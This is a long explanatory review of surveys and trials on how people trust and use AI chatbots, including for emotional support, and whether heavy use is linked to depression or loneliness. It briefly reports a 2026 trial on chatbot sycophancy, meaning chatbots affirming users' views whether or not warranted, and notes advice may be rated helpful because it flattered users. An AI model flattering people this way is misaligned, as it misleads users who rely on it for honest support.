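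Even one pollster can get different results within weeks. In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. The overall share must therefore have been below 71%, the figure YouGov had found with a similar question three weeks earlier.

### Do people think chatbots help the lonely?

Pew asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether AI chatbots do more to hurt or to help people who use them for support with loneliness, depression or stress. More people said "hurt" than "help" in all three cases (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*). The table gives the percentages for each group.

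| Group | Loneliness: hurt / help | Depression: hurt / help | Stress: hurt / help |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 39 / 19 | 36 / 17 | 29 / 22 |
| Ages 18–29 | 49 / 23 | 41 / 23 | 32 / 30 |
| Ages 30–49 | 40 / 23 | 36 / 20 | 28 / 25 |
| Ages 50–64 | 36 / 19 | 34 / 15 | 29 / 20 |
| Ages 65 and over | 32 / 11 | 32 / 8 | 27 / 13 |
| White | 43 / 16 | 39 / 14 | 31 / 19 |
| Hispanic | 35 / 23 | 31 / 22 | 28 / 26 |
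| Black | 30 / 21 | 25 / 16 | 21 / 23 |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 25 / 37 | 26 / 30 | 21 / 34 |

The rest said that chatbots neither help nor hurt, or that they weren't sure. About three in ten were unsure on each question.

Adults under 30 are more likely than those aged 65 and over to have an opinion on whether chatbots hurt lonely people, but those who have one are no more pessimistic. In the younger group, 49% said that chatbots hurt lonely people and 15% were unsure, compared with 32% and 40% in the older group. Among people who took a side, 68% of the younger group and 74% of the older group said "hurt".

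Asian adults were the only group clearly more likely to say that chatbots help with loneliness and stress, and they were nearly evenly split on depression. Opinions on these three questions varied little or not at all by gender, education or income. Asian adults also use chatbots unusually often. Kikuchi and colleagues note that differences in education and income do not fully explain why racial and ethnic groups use and view AI differently.

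The poll measures what people believe about chatbots, and those beliefs may be wrong. Few respondents have used a chatbot for companionship, so most are judging an experience they haven't had. Many have probably read about the unusual, high-profile cases that Kikuchi and colleagues mention. A young woman who finds ChatGPT comforting after a bad day might still answer "hurt" because she is thinking of someone else who talks to it all night.

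### Why use can rise while trust stays low

Americans' use of AI has risen quickly, but their attitudes toward it have not improved. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, although the question changed somewhat. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose slightly, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, and in March 2026 Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described use as growing while opinions worsened.

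One explanation is that many uses require little trust. Users can test a spreadsheet formula that a chatbot writes, or read a message it drafts to their landlord before sending it. About 30% of American adults, or roughly six in ten of those who use chatbots, say chatbots help their productivity. People can find a chatbot helpful while still checking everything it produces.

People also encounter AI without seeking it out. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Someone searching for a plumber, for example, may read the summary because it appears first on the page.

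Whether people use AI also depends on how much they trust the alternatives. The Reuters Institute reports that using AI to evaluate news sources is popular in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in countries such as Hungary and Romania, where people trust the news less. A reader in Budapest might have doubts about a chatbot but still trust it more than a newspaper she considers a government mouthpiece.

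People may accept AI in one role and reject it in another. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) argues from a survey of nine countries that audiences increasingly get information through AI but do not want it making their news.

The share of users who trust chatbots can fall even if nobody changes their mind. For example, 30 people in a village of 100 might use chatbots, with 20 of them trusting what they read. Over the next year 20 more people start, mostly because their employers ask them to, and only five of them trust it. If the original 20 still do, 25 of the 50 users now trust chatbots, and the share has dropped from 67% to 50%. This tends to happen when the people keenest on chatbots start using them first.

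### Do trusting people use chatbots more?

In the United States, people who use AI more tend to think better of it. The Annenberg survey divided adults into non-users, light users and heavy users, defining heavy users as those who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month. In June and July 2026, about a third of adults were heavy users. Among them, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among non-users, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. These figures are only a rough measure of trust because they reflect expectations about the country rather than ratings of a chatbot's answers.

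Heavy users were more optimistic than non-users about some effects of AI but not others. Forty-four percent of heavy users expected AI to be good for education and skills, compared with 14% of non-users, but 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected it to harm privacy and data security. Perhaps heavy users became more optimistic about education through experience, such as seeing a chatbot explain algebra to their children, whereas using one shows them little about what happens to their data. The same pattern would appear, though, if people who expected to learn a lot from AI were the ones who started using it, and worries about privacy kept hardly anyone away.

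Adults under 30 are more likely than those aged 65 and over to be heavy users (37% vs. 21%), but they are also more likely to expect AI to harm the country (47% vs. 30%). A group's heavy use of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether its members trust it.

The link between use and optimism has at least two possible explanations. People who trust AI may be more willing to try it and keep using it, or using it may reassure them because it proves more useful than they expected. Using AI could also reduce trust. For example, a lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case will probably trust it less next time.

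A *panel*, which questions the same people repeatedly, can help separate these explanations. A researcher could compare people who used AI equally often in February and check whether the more trusting ones used it more by July. She could also compare people who trusted AI equally in February and check whether the heavier users trusted it more by July. If only the first pattern appeared, trust would be the likelier cause.

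In the Annenberg panel survey, 1,241 people answered both in February–March and in June–July 2026. Its published results do not include these comparisons, but they show that AI use fell between the two rounds. The share using it almost every day dropped from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Near-daily use fell most among adults under 30, from 25% to 14%, perhaps because many students were on holiday by the second round. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be due to chance.

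The change in use was too small to test whether using AI less makes people distrust it. Suppose that using AI caused the whole 25-point gap in negative views between non-users and heavy users. If 5% of adults went from heavy use to none, negative views would then rise by only about 1.25 points across the population. The survey's margin of error for changes within the same people is nearly three times that.

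The gap between non-users and heavy users seemed to widen. Negative views rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. The groups are small, so each change could be due to chance. Even if both changes were real, people may not have changed their minds, because the survey sorted them into groups again each time. For example, a heavy user who disliked AI in February and stopped using it by June would have lowered the share of negative views among heavy users and raised it among non-users.

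Heavier users of AI tend to have a better opinion of it, but these surveys do not show whether the use or the opinion comes first. The national trend does not show this either. Americans' views of AI worsened as use grew, which could mean that use does not reliably raise trust, or that something else, such as fear for their jobs, outweighed its effect.

### Trust and emotional dependence

In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, participants who trusted the chatbot more also showed more emotional dependence on it and more problematic use. This is the most direct evidence linking trust to the harms researchers worry about, but it is an association, even though the trial was randomised.

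Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, but not to different levels of trust. Randomisation therefore doesn't protect their comparison of trusting and wary participants, who differed in other ways too, as they would in a survey.

If Lena had joined the trial, she might have come to both trust ChatGPT and depend on it for several reasons. Trust might have led her to confide in it until she found it hard to do without. Dependence might have come first, since people who rely on something every night have a motive to believe it is reliable. Or both might have come from having nobody else in the city to ask. The questionnaires could also strengthen the link between trust and dependence, because people who tend to agree with any statement would score higher on both. A few high scorers could also account for much of the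 association.

To find out whether trust causes dependence, researchers would have to change how much a randomly chosen group of participants trusts the chatbot. For example, they could show a random half of the participants a list of the chatbot's mistakes before the first conversation, then check after a month whether that half was less dependent on it than the other half.

A 2026 trial tested the effects of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not that is warranted. It found no difference in these effects between people who already trusted AI advice and people who were sceptical of it.

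The two results are compatible. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, trusting people scored higher on dependence. The sycophancy trial compared how much people changed, and a trusting person and a sceptic could start at different levels and still change by the same amount. The trials also measured different outcomes and different kinds of trust, since trusting AI advice in general is not the same as trusting a particular chatbot after talking to it for a month.

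Still, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one. If half the participants in a trial trust AI and half do not, the effect within each half is less certain because it is estimated from fewer people, and the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is twice as wide as for the overall effect. A trial that can easily detect a small overall effect may therefore miss a moderate difference between trusting and sceptical people. But if the result holds, people who think they are too sceptical to be swayed by a flattering chatbot may be wrong.

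## What do users say chatbots do to their wellbeing?

In Pew's June 2026 poll, more Americans said chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than said they help. In surveys, interviews and studies of online forums, people who have turned to a chatbot for support mostly say it was useful, though some also describe comfort that felt hollow, growing dependence and a fear of losing the chatbot.

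### How many people seek support from a chatbot

*AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* (2026) surveyed 584 adults who use generative AI and found that 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping. Among those in severe distress, the share was 47.0%. Avi Blizovsky (2026), of the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports that the respondents lived in Israel and that people who had done this only once were counted. The 47.0% excludes distressed people who don't use AI.

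In this study, distress was the main predictor of whether people sought support from AI. Among equally distressed people, those who disliked depending on others were less likely to seek it than those who were comfortable with closeness.

Three more surveys covered similar uses. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 young Americans in November 2025, led by the research organisation RAND. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,805 American adults in October 2025. *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (Ipsos BVA, 2026) covers 3,800 young people in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. The French data protection authority, CNIL, commissioned the survey with the insurer Groupe VYV.

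| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support* | Adult AI users in Israel | Seeking emotional support or coping advice at least once | 29.3% |
| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asking for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Americans aged 18–49 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns in a typical week | 35.3% |
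| Ipsos BVA, French respondents | Ages 11–25 | Asking for advice about stress, low mood, people close to them or conflicts | 48% |

More people in one American survey did this every week than had ever done it in another. The respondents' ages explain part of the gap, and recruitment probably explains more. RAND built its panel from random samples of postal addresses. Ueda and colleagues used a commercial panel of people who take surveys online, who may also be keener on AI, and they warn against treating their figures as national estimates. The French figure is high partly because the definition is broad enough to include a student asking ChatGPT how to settle an argument with a flatmate. The shares in the other three countries were higher still, from 54% in Sweden to 63% in Germany.

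More young Americans are asking chatbots for mental health advice, but the increase has come from those who do so less than once a month. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that 13.1% had sought such advice when surveyed in February and March 2025, and 65.5% of those did so at least monthly. In a November survey with slightly different wording, 19.2% had sought advice, 42.8% of them at least monthly. Multiplying each pair of figures shows that the share of all young people who sought advice at least monthly was 8.6% in the first survey and 8.2% in the second.

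### How helpful they find it

In the November survey, 25.0% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice found it very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful. These percentages come from fewer than 200 users. Two of the three possible answers were favourable, and none allowed respondents to say that the advice had made things worse. A girl whose chatbot encouraged her into a damaging confrontation with a friend would have to choose "not helpful", the same answer as a boy who got bland tips about breathing.

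Ueda and colleagues asked people to rate getting help from AI and from a mental health professional on pairs of adjectives such as "useless" and "useful". Respondents as a whole preferred professionals, but the 99 heaviest users rated the two almost equally. Ueda and colleagues describe this group as regularly spending hours discussing their mental health with AI, but the group includes anyone who discussed it with AI daily, even for five minutes. Others qualified by doing so for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or at least an hour on three or four.

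*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* includes one of the larger surveys of a single chatbot's users. In November 2024, OpenAI showed a pop-up questionnaire to users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of voice users.

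The questionnaire had 11 items, including "ChatGPT has supported me in coping with difficult emotional situations" and "I can tell ChatGPT things I don't feel comfortable sharing with other people". Respondents rated their agreement with ten of them on a five-point scale. Both groups tended to agree that ChatGPT had helped them cope, power users slightly more. Power users were also slightly more likely to call it a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. The small differences are surprising because power users used voice far more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* acknowledges that people chose whether to answer, and that the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

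Seeing a chatbot as a friend looks much more common in the French survey than in OpenAI's, but the French survey asked only people who had used AI for personal problems, whereas OpenAI asked voice users in general. Of the 475 French respondents who were asked, 54% said they sometimes thought of AI as a friend and 61% as a confidant. Most of those who said yes chose "yes, in part", and only 15% said "yes, totally" about a friend.

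Ipsos BVA asked all 1,000 French respondents whether AI can help people feel better, and 51% agreed. The share was 73% among those who used it for personal matters and 31% among everyone else. Of all respondents, 55% agreed that using AI could isolate them from others, and 47% agreed that it could weaken their wellbeing. These questions are about what AI can do, so someone may agree with all three without having noticed any effect on themselves.

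### What they value

Ipsos BVA also asked the 475 French respondents why they took personal matters to AI, and let them tick several reasons. The table compares the answers of those who turned to AI for this at least once a day with the answers of those who did so only occasionally.

| Reason | All | Daily | Occasional |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is always available | 51% | 51% | 46% |
| It is easier than talking to a real person | 40% | 42% | 36% |
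| For fun | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| To feel listened to without judgement | 36% | 50% | 25% |
| To talk about things they tell nobody | 35% | 44% | 28% |
| To understand their emotions | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| To feel good or calm down | 28% | 38% | 24% |
| Seeing a psychologist costs too much | 19% | 29% | 10% |

Daily and occasional users valued availability about equally. They differed most on feeling heard without judgement, which daily users chose twice as often. Perhaps people who feel heard by a chatbot come back more, or people with nobody else to listen use it more and appreciate it more. The groups are small, so differences of a few points mean little.

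Anxious young people value chatbots partly because they find other people hard to talk to. Among French respondents whose answers suggested an anxiety disorder, 58% found it easy to discuss their problems with AI, 55% with friends and 36% with parents. Among the rest, the figures were 49%, 74% and 71%. AI's narrow lead over friends in the anxious group could be due to chance, but the drop of 35 points for parents could not. (In the French sample as a whole, 51% found AI easy to talk to. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) attributes that figure to all 3,800 respondents, but it was 56% or 57% in each of the other countries.)

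People give similar reasons in their own descriptions. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) collected the latest 500 posts, with comments, from each of 11 Reddit forums. Four were about AI companions, five about religion or spirituality, one about mental health and one about the future of technology. The researchers sorted what people wrote into themes such as constant availability, anonymity, a safe place to vent and help with organising one's thoughts.

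Many posters did not want to burden other people. One turned to ChatGPT after finding that keeping quiet to spare friends made things worse. Another said the conversations were like talking things through with a version of themselves and had taught them some self-compassion. Users also rehearsed difficult conversations with chatbots before having them with the real person.

Earlier interviews had produced similar accounts. *Generative AI chatbots like ChatGPT can act as an "emotional sanctuary"* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which many people who used chatbots for their mental health spoke of emotional sanctuary and insightful guidance. Hao Yu, one of the researchers on the RAND-led surveys, gives a simpler explanation in an interview for *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026), saying that AI is patient, needs no appointment and is rarely harsh.

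### What they complain about

The same Reddit users often described both benefits and problems. One person found chatbots comforting but had noticed how easy it was to rely on them "instead of reaching out to real people". Another, who worked unusual hours and had nobody at home, had begun to look forward to getting back each evening to chat with a chatbot. Some former enthusiasts urged others to stop using chatbots and meet people.

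Users also complained that chatbots' comfort could feel hollow. One user had cried to an AI character during a depressive spell and felt comforted until the replies switched to generic crisis messages, which felt impersonal and made things worse. Companies have good reason to direct people in danger to human help, but this user wanted somewhere to vent and felt rejected by the standard message. Other users of role-play apps objected that characters had turned innocent stories sexual.

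These posts are good evidence that users have these experiences, but they don't reliably show how common the experiences are. Huang and colleagues do not count how many users reported each benefit or problem, and they warn that people who post on Reddit may not be typical. Someone who found a chat mildly useful has little reason to post about it in a forum for Replika users. Huang and colleagues also paraphrased the posts to protect people's privacy, so the wording is partly theirs.

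### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Chatbot users depend on a company that can change or withdraw the chatbot at any time. In the best-known case, users grieved after Replika removed erotic role-play, but people also worry about losses that have not happened. One Reddit user who was seeing a psychologist still relied heavily on AI characters to cope with anxiety, alcoholism and an abusive situation, and hoped the characters would never change. Another expected to "go back to being alone" without them.

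In a survey, OpenAI asked users separately whether they would be upset by losing access to ChatGPT for a while, by a significant change in its voice, and by a significant change in its "personality". The questions about voice and personality matter because an update can change how a chatbot talks while leaving it just as useful for practical tasks. Power users and other users both seemed sensitive to such changes, and power users expected to be slightly more upset.

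Ipsos BVA asked French AI users how they would react if AI no longer existed tomorrow. Some 29% said it would change almost nothing, and 42% said they would be a little bothered but soon get used to it. Another 22% said they would be really disappointed because many things would be harder, 5% said they would feel stressed or lost, and 2% said they would feel lonelier because they often talk to AI when things go badly. In total, 29% gave one of the last three answers, compared with 42% of those who used AI for personal matters and 44% of those with signs of an anxiety disorder.

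The 2% probably understates how many would miss the company. Each person could give only one answer, so someone who expected to be both disappointed and lonelier had to choose. The question also asked about all AI at once. A user attached to one character might say in a survey that losing AI in general wouldn't bother them, yet be distraught when that character's manner changes. People are often poor at predicting their own reactions, so an experiment in which they stop using AI provides better evidence.

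### Why feeling helped and being helped can differ

A user could feel calmer after each conversation with a chatbot but lonelier after a month, if the evenings spent chatting keep them from making friends. To detect this, researchers need to measure both mood around each conversation, as a UK trial covered later did, and wellbeing over a longer period.

Lena might also have felt better without ChatGPT. She is most likely to open it when she feels worst, and most bad moods lift. If her distress is usually 4 out of 10 and she turns to ChatGPT when it reaches 8, it will probably be lower the next morning whatever she does. If it falls to 5, she may credit ChatGPT with the whole three-point drop, although a night's sleep alone might have lowered it by two.

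Memory adds further error. McBain and colleagues asked young people how helpful chatbots' advice had been. Some had to sum up many conversations over months, and one striking success or failure may have dominated their answers. McBain and colleagues also suggest that people may rate advice as helpful because it flattered them.

Surveys of current users also miss people who stopped using the chatbot. For example, a chatbot might help 50 of the 100 people who try it for support. If 40 of those 50 keep using it, but only 10 of the others do, a survey of the remaining users will find that it helped 80% of them. OpenAI's pop-up could reach only people who still used ChatGPT. The RAND-led surveys avoid this problem because they asked about anyone who had ever sought advice, including people who tried it once and stopped.

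Comparing users with non-users can also hide a benefit if lonelier people are more likely to turn to AI. CRÉDOC, a French institute that studies living conditions, found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or relational purposes always or often feel lonely, compared with 18% of the rest of the population. Even if talking to AI made these users a little less lonely, they could still be much lonelier than other people.

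The hardest problem with users' own reports is that users cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. A user knows how she felt after talking to ChatGPT, but not whether she would otherwise have phoned her sister, gone to bed or lain awake until three. Even mediocre comfort is a gain if she would have lain awake.

Existing surveys give only limited evidence of what people would do without a chatbot. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3% of young people who had sought advice from a chatbot had told nobody they had done so. Some of them may still have discussed the problem itself with someone, since a boy can talk to his mother about a breakup without mentioning that he also asked ChatGPT. Young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot for advice (27.7% had), which suggests that many use chatbots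 alongside professional help.

Ueda and colleagues asked more directly whether AI had replaced care. Among 511 people who had used both AI and a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they started using AI. Some may have replaced a therapist with a chatbot, but others may have finished treatment, recovered or lost their insurance. A survey that measures only whether visits fell cannot distinguish between these reasons.

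### The case for taking users at their word

Readers can be too skeptical of what users say about chatbots, since loneliness scores are also self-reports, just collected in a standard form. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that self-reported data may not capture users' true feelings. This applies to the trial's loneliness scores as much as to a user's remark that ChatGPT helped.

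Standard questionnaires can also miss what users care about. Huang and colleagues object that most research focuses on outcomes and shows little about how a conversation provides support. None of the eight statements on the short loneliness scale is about finally saying aloud something one had told nobody. The PHQ-9 for depression has no item about rehearsing a difficult talk with one's father and then having it. If a user says these things mattered, an unchanged score on either scale is no reason to think they are mistaken.

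A person may also value the relief itself. Few people would call a painkiller useless because the headache would have gone by morning. Similarly, Lena may be glad that a chatbot made fifty bad evenings easier, even if she is just as lonely at the end of the year.

These arguments are convincing about what users feel and value, but much weaker about causes. Lena knows best whether she felt calmer last night, but she has no special insight into whether ChatGPT has made her lonelier since winter, because that depends on how lonely she would have been without it. This applies to her complaints as well as her praise. If she blames the chatbot for her isolation, she may be overlooking the effect of her move to a new city.

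Users' accounts are especially useful for deciding what to measure. A trial could ask participants whether they had somewhere to talk about things they don't tell other people, and compare the answers of those assigned to use a chatbot with those of people assigned to go without one. Larger surveys of such experiences are under way. In July 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre announced an EU-wide study of how young people use and trust chatbots for emotional support, and how this might affect their relationships with their parents (*New research survey for young users of AI chatbots*, 2026).

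## Are frequent users more depressed or lonely than other people?

Americans who use AI every day report slightly more symptoms of depression than those who use it less. Among students and users of companion chatbots, the purpose of the conversations seems to matter more than their frequency. There is less evidence about loneliness, and the results differ between groups of users. Almost all of these findings come from surveys taken at one point in time, so they can't explain why some users feel worse.

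### Daily use and depression

In the largest study, Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025. They recruited through commercial online panels, which people choose to join, and weighted the answers to match the national population. The 10.3% who used AI at least daily averaged 7.4 on the PHQ-9, a 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 6.3 for everyone else. Daily users were also a little more anxious and irritable.

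The gap hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than those who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62). Answering "several days" instead of "not at all" about one symptom, such as poor sleep, adds one point.

People who used AI several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher than non-users. If AI use caused the symptoms, using it several times a day might be expected to do more harm than using it once. But the two estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest increase with more frequent use, and how often people use AI is a poor measure of how long they spend using it.

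Perlis and colleagues also compared how many people reached 10 points, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms.

| AI use | 10 points or more | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least daily | 688 | 1,464 | 2,152 |
| Less often or never | 4,797 | 13,898 | 18,695 |

The odds of reaching the threshold are the number of people who did divided by the number who didn't. For daily users that is 688 / 1,464, or 0.470, and for the others 4,797 / 13,898, or 0.345. Dividing the first by the second gives a raw odds ratio of about 1.36. (Between one and two hundred people seem to have had no PHQ-9 score, and leaving them out gives 1.35.)

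The published odds ratio is lower, at 1.29, mainly because it adjusts for people's backgrounds. Daily users were more likely to be aged 25 to 44 (54%, compared with 37% of the others), and adults of that age tend to report more depression than pensioners, which raises the raw ratio. Daily users were also richer, better educated and more often men, which lowers it. On balance, these differences probably exaggerated the link, since the adjusted ratio is lower than the raw one. The survey weights may also explain some of the change.

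An odds ratio of 1.29 compares odds, so it does not mean that 29% more people are depressed. About 25.9% of the less frequent users reached the threshold, and multiplying their odds by 1.29 brings that to 31.1%, or roughly five more people in every hundred.

Scientists disagree about whether such a difference is worth worrying about. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, called the correlations "trivial in size". Knowing whether someone uses AI daily does explain only about 0.25% of the variation in depression scores. But tens of millions of Americans use chatbots every day, so if daily use caused five extra cases of depression per hundred users, it would affect well over a million people. Doubt about what causes the link is therefore a much better reason to dismiss it than its small size.

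The link also varied with age. The odds ratio was 1.54 among people aged 45 to 64 and 1.32 among those aged 25 to 44, with no clear link in the youngest and oldest groups. Perlis and colleagues write in their summary that the link held "particularly among younger users", which fits poorly with these figures. Lee (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) use and depressive symptoms*, suggests that people in midlife may turn to AI under the strain of work, caring for relatives or a troubled marriage. Sample size may also explain part of the pattern. Only 214 daily users were aged 18 to 24 and 155 were 65 or over, so the survey could easily have missed a link of the same size in those groups.

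### Personal use

Perlis and colleagues asked people whether they used AI for personal purposes, work or school, and allowed more than one answer. After the researchers accounted for the other two uses, only personal use was associated with higher depression scores, by 0.31 points, or about 0.05 SD.

This is hard to interpret because 87% of daily users ticked "personal", which covers anything from asking for a recipe to asking whether life is worth living. Lee divides personal use into solving practical problems, seeking advice or reassurance, and seeking company. Lee predicts that seeking company will have the strongest link with depression and loneliness, but the survey can't test this.

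It did allow a check on whether social media use, which researchers have also linked to depression, could explain the result. People who spend all day online might both scroll and chat more. AI use and social media use had a correlation of 0.00, so, as expected, adjusting for social media use didn't change the result. The lack of any correlation is surprising. David Harley of the British Psychological Society, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, thinks AI may be affecting a different set of people than social media does.

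### Students in China

Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Frequency*, surveyed 3,283 university students, mostly in Guangxi, China, and found no link between how often they used AI and how depressed they were. Students who used AI one standard deviation more often had 0.016 standard deviations fewer symptoms on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Frequency had no clear link with life satisfaction either.

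What the students used AI for did make a difference. The table gives the coefficients for five of the eight purposes, adjusted for frequency of use, the other purposes and family background. These coefficients depend partly on how common each purpose is, so the last column converts each one into the gap between students who used AI for that purpose and those who did not.

| Purpose | Share of students | Coefficient for depressive symptoms | Gap in SD |
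|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 87.0% | −0.089 | −0.26 |
| Translation | 61.0% | −0.058 | −0.12 |
| Help with writing | 65.6% | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| Programming | 17.4% | 0.057 | 0.15 |
| Chat or companionship | 19.3% | 0.039 | 0.10 |

Students who used AI for company were slightly more depressed, as Lee would expect, but the difference was at least as large for those who used it for writing or programming. Perhaps students who are struggling with a course hand more of the work to AI, or perhaps some subjects involve more programming and more stress. The results do not show a clear split between harmless practical use and harmful emotional use.

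Cao and colleagues suggest that the good and bad sides of frequent use may cancel out. Students who used AI more often felt more competent with it and better able to judge its answers, and those who did were less depressed. Frequent users were also more likely to agree that they feel anxious when they cannot use AI, and those who agreed were more depressed. The researchers estimated how much each pattern contributed to the link between use and depression by multiplying the associations within it. Competence and judgement together contributed −0.025 and anxiety 0.037. The total, 0.013 after rounding, could be due to chance.

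That explanation relies heavily on a single question about anxiety. Anxious students will tend to agree that being without AI makes them anxious, as they might about being without their phones, and anxious people are more often depressed. The link from frequent use to anxiety to depression could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to worry.

The Chinese and American results conflict less than they seem to. Cao and colleagues asked how often students used AI for study or work, and the American survey found no clear link with depression for either purpose, or among people of student age. The average student in Guangxi also scored 4.27 out of 5 for frequency, where 5 meant "almost every day", so the study mostly compares frequent users with very frequent ones.

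An earlier survey of 1,004 Chinese students found that chatbot users were more depressed than non-users, and that the more depressed users chatted more often, according to the 2026 review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Only 45.8% of those students used chatbots, most of them one to three days a week, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review mainly about psychosis. When fewer than half of students use a chatbot, those who do may have a particular reason, such as having nobody to talk to. Chatbot use is a much weaker sign of such a reason once nearly everyone uses one for coursework.

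Chatbot users were also more depressed and anxious in *New Horizons in Higher Education*, a survey of 298 health sciences students at a private university in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers think this "likely reflects help-seeking rather than causation". Their statistical model predicts chatbot use from depression, but it would also have found a link if it had predicted depression from chatbot use, so they did not test their explanation.

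### Companionship on Character.AI

Studies of companion chatbot users are a better test of whether people who seek company from a chatbot feel worse. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented or famous characters. Participants had used the app for over a month and talked to at least three characters, and half had used it for more than a year.

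Even on this app, only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it. But 51.0% described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Many of them used the app for entertainment, and people can role-play a romance with a fictional character without looking for a partner.

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six questions from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, one of them about loneliness. People who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower than other users who chatted equally intensively. They describe their coefficients as standardised, but the baseline in this model is 4.57, and a standardised score should have a baseline near zero. The gap is therefore probably about half a point on the questionnaire's scale, not half a standard deviation. Wellbeing was also lower among people who described their chatbot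 as a companion and, among the 237 participants who donated chat logs, in those whose logs showed more companionship.

More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, by 0.27 for each standard deviation of intensity. The researchers measured intensity by combining daily minutes and the number of chatbots a person used with responses to five statements about emotional connection and how far chatbots had become part of daily life. An enthusiast who chats for twenty minutes a day could therefore score higher than a bored user who chats for an hour, and enthusiasm may go with feeling well. In the smaller group that donated chat logs, the link between intensity and wellbeing disappeared.

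The two findings are connected. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. With intensity measured in SDs from the average, their model puts the gap at

−0.40 − 0.31 × intensity.

The gap in wellbeing between companionship users and other users is 0.09 for people one SD below average intensity and 0.71 for people one SD above. In the model, the gap widens because wellbeing rises by 0.30 with each SD of intensity among other users but barely changes among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, not when they used descriptions of the relationship or chat logs.

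Companionship users who told chatbots more about themselves also had lower wellbeing. One reason may be that people who are already struggling have more distress to disclose, so the link would appear even if disclosing did them no harm. In the logs, 60.8% of conversations where people revealed a lot involved emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts.

Wellbeing was more strongly associated with having people to confide in than with any measure of chatbot use. It was about half a point higher for each standard deviation increase in the number of friends and relatives participants could talk to about private matters. People with fewer confidants were also slightly more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. In a model that included the number of confidants, the wellbeing gap for companionship users was 0.22 instead of 0.48. Some of that drop is probably because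 the model left out intensity of use, but some may well be because companionship users had fewer confidants.

People with few others to confide in had lower wellbeing whether or not they used chatbots for company, so chatbot companionship did not seem to make up for having few confidants. This does not show that the chatbots made their wellbeing worse. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* goes beyond the evidence, since the researchers surveyed each person once and loneliness was a sixth of the wellbeing score. By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely.

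### A small group of emotional users

Even very heavy users of a general-purpose assistant rarely have emotional conversations with it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, an OpenAI study, followed about 6,000 power users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who chatted mostly in English, for three months. The researchers ran EmoClassifiers, which detect signs of emotional attachment, on each user's voice conversations.

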